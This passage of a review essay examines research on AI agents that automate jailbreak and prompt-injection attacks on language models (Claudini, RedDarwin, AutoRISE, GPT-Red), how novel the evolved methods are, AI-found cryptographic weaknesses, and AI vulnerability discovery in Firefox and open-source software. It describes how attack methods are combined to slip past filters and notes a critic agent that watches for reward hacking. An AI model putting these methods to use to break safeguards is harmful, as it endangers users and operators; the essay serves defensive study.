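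The average rise of 28.5 points across 47 methods is too large to be explained by random variation. Each development score covers 200 replies, so its standard error is at most about 3.5 points, and averaging over the methods shrinks the error further. Some of the rise could come from fitting the methods to the practice requests, since the agent used the same 50 throughout.

The automated judge is less of a worry here than in AutoRISE, because two people also scored 100 replies from these experiments. One agreed with the judge on 95 replies and the other on 96. The judge counted 47 successes and the two people counted 42 and 45, so it slightly overcounted, but not nearly enough to account for the improvement. However, the sample was almost evenly split between successes and failures, so it gives less information about the judge's errors on well-defended models.

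### Which methods carry over to new models

For the held-out test, Ma and colleagues froze the 65 evolved methods and reported results for 16 of them on 50 new requests. The seven targets included three models that the agent had never practiced on. On those three, the 16 evolved methods had a mean success rate of 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the baselines. Results for 16 methods can't establish how well a typical one of the 65 carries over to new requests and models.

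Individual methods were much less reliable than the average. One method succeeded 96.5% of the time in development but only 12% of the time (6 of 50 requests) on one of the unseen models. The change of requests may explain some of the drop, but its size suggests that the method relied on a weakness that the practice models shared and the new model mostly lacked.

Gautam and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they tried AutoRISE's attacks on unseen models. In both studies, averaging over several unseen models helps compare methods, but a high average is weak evidence that a given method will work on the next model.

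Mao and colleagues found an even clearer case of misleading development scores. Their system includes a "critic", a separate agent that regularly reviews the evidence and looks for reward hacking and gaps. Removing the critic barely changed success during development, which fell from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on held-out tasks fell by 17.8 points.

An attacker with a library of methods doesn't need every one to transfer to a new target, because it can try another when one fails. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent the whole library and allowing it ten calls to the target model for each request. The agent could choose methods, adjust them and write extra code. It succeeded on all 50 requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% of them against Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 and 80% against Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. On average, it found 2.6 methods that worked for each request.

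These rates are not directly comparable with the 64.6% above, because the agent had up to ten tries and needed only one success, while the earlier test used each method in a fixed form. Ma and colleagues suggest that the perfect score may be due to weaknesses Sol shares with GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from the same family that was one of the four practice models.

The comparison with older systems is also a bit lopsided. On Sol and Sonnet, the agent did better with its first call than any of three older systems did with all ten. The ten-call limit covered only calls to the target, so the systems could use very different amounts of computation elsewhere. It also stopped one of the older systems, TAP, early, because TAP is designed to explore a large tree of possible prompts. The result is most relevant to an attacker who can send a target only a few messages before someone notices.

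To test how much of this success came from the evolved methods rather than the agent's own ability, Ma and colleagues gave two agents different collections and 20 requests against Gemini-3.8-Flash, again with ten calls per request.

| Agent | No library | Original 47 methods only | Original and evolved methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok-Build | 30% | not reported | 50% |

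The library clearly helped Kimi-Code. Adding the evolved methods to the originals made a difference of five requests out of 20, which is suggestive but could be partly luck. Grok-Build gained less, and on its first call it did slightly worse with the library than without it. An agent still has to choose the right method for the target, and some agents seem better at that than others.

### From models to products

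*Claudini* and *RedDarwin* tested their attacks on language models without the safeguards of a finished product. A company that runs a chatbot can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious behavior and suspend accounts. An attack that works on the model might fail against one of these measures, or it might work once and get the attacker banned. The percentages therefore estimate how vulnerable the models are, not how often an attacker would succeed against the service people use.

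Mao and colleagues tested something closer to a real product, the agent software of Claude Code and Codex, and looked for attacks that led to harmful actions as well as harmful text. But they ran that software with models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. Their explanations achieved a 47.0% held-out success rate against those combinations, and the same software with its usual models could be easier or harder to attack.

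Results also varied widely between the three benchmarks. Averaged over the two agents, attacks succeeded about 76% of the time on one benchmark, 42% on another and 23% on the third, a set of prompt injections in shopping, software development and everyday tasks. An overall average such as 47.0% therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Mao and colleagues compared their system mainly with other automated searches, but they also replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published, without any search. Those attacks averaged 37.0%, better than every other automated search except the new system, which cuts its lead from 14 points to 10. On one of the three benchmarks, the published attacks did slightly better than the new system. An automated search that does worse than existing attacks hasn't achieved much,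 though this comparison isn't quite fair because the creators made those attacks for their own benchmarks.

Even a well-chosen baseline can be weak because of a bug in its code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks and defenses, corrected errors in existing attack software, and the corrections alone raised attack success rates by up to 28%. *Claudini* and RedDarwin both depend on implementations of dozens of published methods. If one of those implementations contained a bug, an agent that fixed it would appear to have improved the method. Tuning the baseline with a program like Optuna wouldn't remove this problem, because tuning changes only the settings, not the code.

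## How new the invented methods are

An attack method can be new because it has better settings, combines known parts in a new way, or contains a new underlying idea. Any of these can produce a program that didn't exist before and that outscores every method in the starting library, so a high score doesn't show which kind of novelty a method has.

| What is new | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
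| The settings | A tuning program that can't change the algorithm achieves the same improvement |
| The combination | Every part traces back to earlier work, but tuning any one earlier method doesn't achieve the same improvement |
| The underlying idea | Experts can't trace some part to earlier work, and the improvement disappears without that part |

People who invent attacks can also mistake better settings for a better idea. Panfilov and colleagues found that tuning alone made many published attacks much stronger, so they urge anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of the old ones.

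### The case for recombination

*Claudini* gives the most detailed account of where its agents' methods came from. Panfilov and colleagues found that the agents mostly merged and tuned existing methods, and they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". They describe 14 designs from Claude's main run, and at least 86 of the run's 124 versions only changed the settings of one of those designs.

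Tuning doesn't explain the whole gain. Claude's sixth version, which merged parts of two published methods, already beat the best result from Optuna, the tuning program. Claude later merged this design with a variant of one of the same methods. On its own, the variant's best loss was 9.11, against 0.54 for the earlier design (lower is better). But the best of 46 tuned versions of the combination reached 0.12, the lowest loss of the run. By the standards in the table, this design is a new combination.

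The agents also did far worse when they started from GCG alone instead of the full library. With help from a method it found online, Opus still beat the best untuned published method, but not the best tuned one. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

This test is weaker evidence against invention than it seems. Human researchers would also do worse without the literature. Removing the library took away working code and a record of which methods scored best, but the models had probably already learned from many of the same papers in training. Losing the code may therefore have hurt the agents' results more than losing the ideas.

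Opus and Kimi independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea. Panfilov and colleagues suspect it is a local optimum, a solution better than any similar one but not necessarily the best overall. Both agents had the same library and the same score to improve, so they may have found the most promising combination in it. But two separate Claude runs against OpenAI's safety classifier produced very different algorithms that worked about equally well, so the library seems to contain more than one good combination.

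According to its records, much of the improvement from RedDarwin, the system that improves old jailbreaks, also came from combining methods. Ma and colleagues had their agent revise single methods (47 candidates), combine pairs of methods (15) and write methods with no assigned parent (10). In development, the combinations beat the stronger of their two parents by 10.7 points on average.

The agent had the existing library in view even when it wrote the methods with no assigned parent, so these may be less new than they sound. Ma and colleagues broke the 65 methods they kept into 364 distinct mechanisms and found the same mechanisms recurring in all three groups, including this one. The most frequently reused mechanisms didn't consistently appear in the strongest methods, so how mechanisms are combined seems to matter more than any single mechanism.

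The methods with no assigned parent also transferred less well than their average development score of 83.2% suggested. The held-out test covered three of them, along with three combinations, five revisions and five original methods. On the three models the agent had never practiced on, the published results average about 55% for the methods with no assigned parent, 72% for the combinations and 66% for the revisions. These groups are too small to show which approach is best, but the results don't suggest that more freedom led the agent to deeper weaknesses.

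### The case for something more

Panfilov and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what research agents can do. They suspect that their set-up held the agents back, because each experiment was a complete attack run. They think an agent might produce clearly new ideas if it could test part of an idea, look at why it is failing and change course, as a human researcher can.

The run's history gives this explanation some support. Five of the 14 designs got no tuning, while the winning merger got 46 tuned versions. A new idea often starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, so a search that tries each design only once will tend to discard new ideas.

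Panfilov and colleagues didn't test the explanation, but RedDarwin comes close to a partial test. Its agent saw the full record of each attempt, including the failures, and could refine a candidate several times before the system decided whether to keep it. The agent still relied heavily on old mechanisms, which is some evidence that the set-up doesn't fully explain this reliance. The comparison is rough, though, because the two projects differ in many other ways.

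*Claudini* credits Claude with a few new ideas, nearly all of them ways for a search to escape when it gets stuck. For one of these, the paper cites a 2003 handbook chapter on a general optimization technique, so the idea was new to this family of attacks but more than 20 years old elsewhere. Whether it counts as a new idea or a new combination depends on which literature one searches, and human researchers also do plenty of respected work by importing techniques from other fields. The imported technique was part of the best method against the safety classifier. In the main run, however, the designs with new escape mechanisms got no lower than 0.37, well behind the merger's 0.12.

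Gautam and colleagues make a broader claim about AutoRISE, the system in which an agent rewrites the attack program. They say that each increase in the agent's freedom "unlocks qualitatively new attacks". Their evidence is that the success rate rose at each step, which shows that the attacks got stronger but not that they were different in kind. To show that, someone would have to trace the attacks' parts, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

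The best candidate for a new idea for attacking language models comes from *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's trained attacker. Its developers say that one class of attack was "independently novel" when the model found it, and that another research group discovered the same class around the same time. The class appeared only late in training, after simpler attacks were no longer enough. This is more impressive than merging two programs from a supplied library. But the attacker started from GPT-5.5, which was presumably trained on a good deal of text about attacks, and the other group's discovery suggests that existing knowledge was enough to arrive at the idea. OpenAI's researchers also caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

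### Cryptography

The strongest public sign of deeper invention comes from cryptography. Specialists spend years trying to break a scheme before anyone relies on it, so a new attack is one they failed to find. An attack on a scheme is also a general method, because it works against many different keys.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two improved attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affects systems in use. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. The weakened form has fewer rounds than the real one.

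*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (The Next Web) reports that years of expert review had missed the flaws in HAWK and AES. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours of work and halved its key strength. The attack on AES was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Each attack cost about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model largely did the research itself, while people supplied the direction, computing power and extensive checking. It also describes an earlier paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles on the problem behind HAWK, so the model may have started from human work on that attack.

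In November, unreleased Claude models produced a larger theoretical result, a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Two US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, rely on problems of this kind. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, then published the papers so that others could check them.

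The advance lies in how fast the cost of an attack grows. Let *n* be the size of each structured piece of the lattice. If the cost grows like 2ⁿ, doubling *n* squares it. The new algorithm's cost grows much more slowly, in a simple case like

*n*^(log₂ *n*)

and doubling *n* then multiplies the cost by only 2*n*².

The attack is still impractical despite its slower growth. The standards keep *n* at 256 and add more pieces to increase security, but the algorithm exploits a different kind of scaling. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical.

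The result is theoretically important, though. On the day of publication, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result is correct, these structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for a quantum computer. The speedup comes from the same sort of algebraic structure that the standards use. A speedup this large that specialists didn't have is better evidence of a new idea than anything in *Claudini* or RedDarwin. CIRG assessed the attack's cost and importance, not the originality of each step. The papers are public, so experts can now trace those steps.

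They can't do that for the most serious discovery. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

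Governments had already confirmed part of this. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He had learned of it through classified channels and wouldn't identify the algorithms or say who made the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

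The companies have since said that the US announcement referred to their findings, so Whitehouse almost certainly meant at least one of those findings. But Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery, while the companies describe separate ones. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement on December 6 as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

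Outsiders can't judge how original the work was because the algorithms, methods and exact discovery dates have been withheld. A "new" and "valid" discovery could still come from a clever combination of known techniques. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the work the models did. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the finds, whereas the companies credit researchers who were testing the models. The two companies may also have found the same weakness, much as Opus and Kimi settled on the same idea. Still, one lucky run can't easily explain two laboratories separately finding flaws in cryptography that people already rely on.

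### Why old parts can still beat a defense

A defense can fail against a new combination of known methods. A defender who tests a model against each of RedDarwin's 47 original methods, one at a time, leaves 1,081 possible pairs untested. The 364 mechanisms in the evolved methods form 66,066 pairs. Most of these pairs are probably useless or impossible to build, but an attacker needs only a few that work, and Ma and colleagues evaluated just 15 combinations.

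An agent can also combine two attacks by merging them instead of running one after the other. In RedDarwin, the agent could reorganize two methods so that part of one changed how the other worked. A filter that detects each original method might not detect either one in the combination.

Attacks that no longer work are still useful as parts of new ones. One of RedDarwin's original methods succeeded 0.5% of the time, but a revision that kept its central idea reached 60.5%. Ma and colleagues also chose which methods to combine by how well the resulting methods performed, since a mediocre attack can contain a part that works very well elsewhere. Claude's variant with a loss of 9.11 is an extreme example. A defender who drops an attack from the test set because the model now resists it may be removing a part that a later, successful attack will use.

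Defenders can't block every combination separately, so it makes more sense to look for weaknesses that many combinations share. Mao and colleagues sorted their explanations of why attacks on coding agents work into eight families, and a core of these recurred in both agents they tested. Fixing the weaknesses that the core families describe should stop many attacks. But other families appeared only in particular settings, and linking related explanations produced stronger attacks in two of the three scenarios. Defenders would still have to test how the remaining weaknesses work together.

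Attacks that recombine known methods use mostly public parts, so a defender can run the same kind of search over those parts before an attacker does. A library of old attacks is much less useful in preparing for an attack based on a new idea.

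## Finding software vulnerabilities with AI agents

An agent looking for flaws in ordinary software can often run the program on a suspicious input and see whether it crashes, which is a much better check than a judge model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use AI agents to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and ask a coding agent to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or can report a flaw with an input that triggers it. Many copies of the agent run at once, each starting from a different file so that they don't all find the same bug. At the end, another agent reads each report and filters out flaws that are real but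 trivial.

AI agents are practical for finding vulnerabilities because they can test their suspicions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried older models such as GPT-4 as code reviewers, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), this changed once agents could write and run their own test cases, because they could then drop any suspected bug they couldn't reproduce.

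The check works best on flaws that make a program misuse its memory, because a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect the misuse as it happens. Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real.

Many other flaws don't cause a crash. For example, a program that never checks whether a user is allowed to delete a file will keep running normally when an unauthorized user deletes it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because these are easy to verify, so their results are less informative about other kinds.

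The agent produces an input that triggers one flaw in one program. This is closer to a single attack than to an attack method, at least until someone builds an exploit from it.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

Programmers already had two main ways to search for flaws automatically. *Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. *Static analysis* scans the code for suspicious patterns without running it.

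| Technique | Main strength | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Tries millions of inputs cheaply, and each crash is real | Flaws that only a precisely structured input can reach, and flaws that cause no crash |
| Static analysis | Covers code that no test run reaches | Flaws that don't match its rules, especially those that depend on what the programmer intended |
| AI agent | Can work out what the code is for and build an input to match | Flaws that require long exact calculations, and flaws that it can't confirm with a test |

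Fuzzers struggle with programs that reject most inputs early. If a file has to follow a complicated format, nearly all random changes break the format, and the program never reaches the flawed code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives uneven coverage as the main weakness of fuzzing. Until recently, Mozilla relied on expert researchers to reason through the source code and find what its fuzzers missed.

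A flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many services use, survived for 16 years even though researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing such libraries. The flaw appears only when a count inside the video becomes far larger than in any normal video. Fuzzing, which tests a program on randomly altered files, is unlikely to produce such a video. Carlini and colleagues were testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found the flaw by reading the code and noticing that two parts of it store the count differently. They don't consider the flaw critical, despite its age, and think it would be hard to exploit.

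Static analysis can examine every line of a program's code, but it often can't tell whether an attacker could make the program reach a suspicious line. Programmers then have to sort real flaws from false alarms, and may stop reading the reports if too many are wrong.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on how well AI agents discover flaws comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, because its organizers planted a known number of flaws. Most other counts of discovered flaws don't show what share was found, because nobody knows how many the software contained. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition over two years. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

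According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA originally gave the total as 70, which would make the share 77%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37%, but the tasks were different.

The 86% figure combines all seven teams' discoveries. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 79.6 points for proving flaws, at up to two points each, so it must have proved at least 40 (possibly including some that nobody had planted).

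The systems used ordinary fuzzers alongside language models, so the total doesn't measure what AI added. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's contribution by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same software. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but they also had the organizers' data and the other teams' code.

| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
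|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzer found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fuzzer missed, AI systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Both missed | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The 22 flaws in the third row are a better measure of AI's contribution than the 54. Zhang and colleagues credit them mainly to language models, since only a few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. The comparison also favored the fuzzer, which ran only on the parts of each program that contained planted flaws and was counted as finding a flaw if any of three runs found it. Triggering most of the 22 required an input in a complicated format or one that passed several checks before reaching the flaw.

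However, 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the systems received a recent code change and had to identify what was wrong with it. Searching a whole program without such a hint is harder.

The teams that relied most on AI did not clearly rank higher. The second-highest score for proofs, 70.1, went to a team that relied on fuzzing and used language models mostly to suggest starting inputs. Theori, whose system gave its agents the most freedom, scored 54.3. But its system stopped working partway through the final, and it had the best score on Java, where nearly all the tasks came early, when most systems were still running. Reliability seems to have affected the scores at least as much as skill at finding flaws.

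The automatic check also rejected some real flaws. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input only once discarded a valid proof. Another needed a different detection tool from the usual one, and only one team used it correctly.

Some systems had trouble telling duplicate flaws from distinct ones. One produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources, and crashed. Others merged reports of different flaws. One program contained five separate flaws in the same function, and some systems treated them as one because they looked so similar. Any count of flaws depends on how the counter decides which reports are duplicates.

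The organizers also tested whether the systems could tell correct static-analysis reports from incorrect ones. They sent them 13 reports, 8 of which were correct. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgment judged 10 and 9 of them correctly. Calling every report correct would have scored 8, so these results are little evidence that the systems could judge reports without running a test.

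Planted flaws may also differ from those programmers introduce by accident. The organizers based most of theirs on past vulnerabilities and made some easy to find in order to test repair. The same systems might therefore find a much smaller share of accidental flaws than the 86% they found here.

### Estimating what nobody found

The systems also found real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects, though it isn't known how many more those projects contain.

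There is a standard way to estimate a hidden total when two separate searches cover the same ground. If the second search keeps finding what the first one already found, there probably isn't much left. When the searches are independent,

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

The challenge can be used to test this formula because the true number of flaws, 63, is known. The fuzzer found 34 flaws and the AI systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, so 32 were found by both. The formula gives 34 × 54 ÷ 32, or about 57. This estimate is too low because the searches weren't independent. Flaws that were hard for the fuzzer were also somewhat harder for the AI systems, so both searches missed some of the same ones.

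A similar estimate for a real program would probably be too low for the same reason, but it would still be more useful than a bare count. Anthropic and Mozilla have reported totals but not the overlap needed to calculate such an estimate.

In an early example of an agent finding a flaw in real software, Google announced in late 2024 that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google had given the agent recent changes to the code as a starting point, as in many of the challenge's tasks. The discovery proves that an agent can find such flaws, but it doesn't show how many the agent missed.

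Two years later, Google had enough cases to compare vulnerabilities discovered with AI to others. Those discovered with AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google*. This may be because people point AI at the kinds of software where such flaws are common, and not because AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

### What the Firefox count includes

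Firefox has the clearest public count of security fixes for a single large program. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organizations at the time.

| Source of the April fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
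| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal work | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla says only that each of the three middle rows is roughly a third of 111. By that estimate, its AI system accounted for about 345 of the fixes, or roughly four in five. The other 78 or so are still about three times a typical month's total. Some of the outside reporters may have used AI too, and Mozilla's own staff were paying much more attention to security than usual.

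False reports are less of a problem here than in most counts because Mozilla counted shipped fixes. More than 100 people contributed code, and they had little reason to fix bugs that didn't exist. Mozilla also checked new findings for duplicates and published a sample of the detailed reports, which it normally keeps private for months. But some of the April peak of 423 fixes is probably a backlog, since the search had been running since February.

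Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings on the kind of crash and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any that looks dangerous, usually without building an exploit to check. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show that each of the 180 high-severity flaws is enough to break into a computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker would generally have to combine several flaws to get through them.

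Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws found in Mozilla's work with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and the system for running agents in parallel that it built and tuned in between. Isolating the new model's effect would require running both models through the same system, on the same version of Firefox, with the same budget.

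Differences in counting rules also make comparisons between companies unreliable. Security researchers often count CVEs, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally discovered bugs under three CVEs. Another company might have given each bug its own CVE, or given internally discovered bugs none.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on Mythos Preview, but it also built the model. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and two earlier models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

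The earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one above them. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the highest. The biggest change was at the highest level, which neither earlier model had reached.

The gap between the models was even larger in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave the models flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in part of Firefox and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. The test left out the browser's outer protections, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a normal copy of Firefox.

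Another weakness of tests on known flaws is that a model may have memorized the answer during training. In a few of Anthropic's other tests, Mythos Preview referred to published instructions for exploiting the flaw being tested. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to unknown flaws, which the model can't have memorized. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines remotely.

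The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The total is a better guide to what a search costs, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

Carlini and colleagues reported in April that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. A much larger check a month later had less favorable results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the program that gives selected organizations access to the model, reports on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms checked most of the reports in the table, and Anthropic checked a few itself.

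| Stage of the open-source scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |

About one in eleven of the checked reports was wrong. That is a low rate for this kind of work, though higher than in Firefox, where all 112 reports were correct. Overstated severity was a bigger problem, since reviewers lowered the severity ratings of 31% of the real flaws.

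Checking only the highest-rated flaws almost inevitably inflates the results somewhat, just as picking the best-looking scores did in Hu and Tang's loops. But the reports in the April review also came from the top of the list, so selection can't easily explain why the later result was worse. The later sample deserves more weight because it is almost nine times larger.

Anthropic estimates that the scan has already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. It multiplied the total of 6,202 reports by 62.4%, the share of checked reports that kept their severity rating. The estimate is reasonable if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, but the true number would be lower if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

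Separately, Anthropic says that about 50 partner organizations have found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and considered the rate of false reports lower than that of human testers. Anthropic does not break down the partners' total as it does the results of the open-source scan, so this larger number has weaker support.

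The security expert Bruce Schneier has objected to this reliance on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) suspects that something is wrong with the data and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them.

Carlini and colleagues have published digital fingerprints of the documents that describe some of the flaws and exploits. When they release a document, anyone will be able to use its fingerprint to confirm that the document existed in April and hasn't changed since. Until then, readers can't use the fingerprint to check what the document says. Most of the thousands of flaws have no published fingerprint.

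### Epoch AI's independent check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is quite uncertain. Some of the scores came from AI companies' own reports, but others came from academic benchmarks and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports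 a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Anthropic's own researchers had the same priority. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them most during testing.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for vulnerability discovery that still left room for improvement, so it counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 major organizations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincides with the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them.

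There is some evidence that other AI tools could have found the flaws Anthropic showcased with Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can recognize several of them, though recognizing a flaw in a known example may be much easier than finding it in a whole project. The better evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools had.

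The curl results show that a new model can find few new flaws in software that people have already searched thoroughly with older models. They don't show that the models are equally good, because curl may not have had many flaws left to find. The large number of discoveries in Firefox is also hard to interpret, since it could come from a better model or from a more intensive search.

Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantage in finding vulnerabilities is that people waste less time on its reports, because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Evidence from Mozilla and Cloudflare fits the claim about false alarms. A model that can build an exploit can use it to confirm that a flaw is real, so models that get better at exploitation should also raise fewer false alarms. The claim about severity is harder to assess. Reviewers lowered the severity rating of nearly a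 third of the real flaws in Anthropic's scan, but there is no comparable figure for an earlier model.

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced wider access for security teams in August. In a newer version of Anthropic's crash test, Mythos 5 triggered a crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates aren't comparable with those from the April test, but they suggest that models outside the Mythos family can now cause many of the same basic crashes.

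### New flaws of known kinds

Nobody had previously reported the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but both belonged to kinds that programmers have known about for decades, such as numbers growing too large for the space reserved for them. A new kind of flaw would be far more serious. Once attackers understood SQL injection, for example, they could look for it on any website with a database.

Almost all the published evidence is of new instances of known kinds of flaw. Mozilla's engineers saw no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and no category of flaw that humans can find but the model can't. Carlini and colleagues describe the techniques in Mythos Preview's exploits as well known, even where the flaws and the way it combined them were new. They add that most human experts also work with known kinds of flaw.

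The lack of new kinds of flaw among the agents' findings is only weak evidence that agents can't find them, because it may partly reflect how people set up the search. Several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge guided their agents with a standard catalog of known weaknesses. AddressSanitizer reports only certain kinds of memory error, so an agent that has to confirm suspected flaws with it would probably discard one of an entirely new kind.

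Mozilla doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding. It argues that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that others could reason about it, which limits how strange a flaw can be. The one danger it sees to this limit is that AI-written code could make programs too complex for people to follow.

Defenders also benefit when a vulnerability is of a known kind, because they can sometimes block the whole kind at once. Outside researchers had repeatedly used one general technique to escape Firefox's *sandbox*, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla eventually changed the design so that the technique no longer worked. According to Mozilla's records, the AI agents tried the technique many times and failed. They might well have found new vulnerabilities of this kind if Mozilla had fixed only the ones that researchers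 reported.

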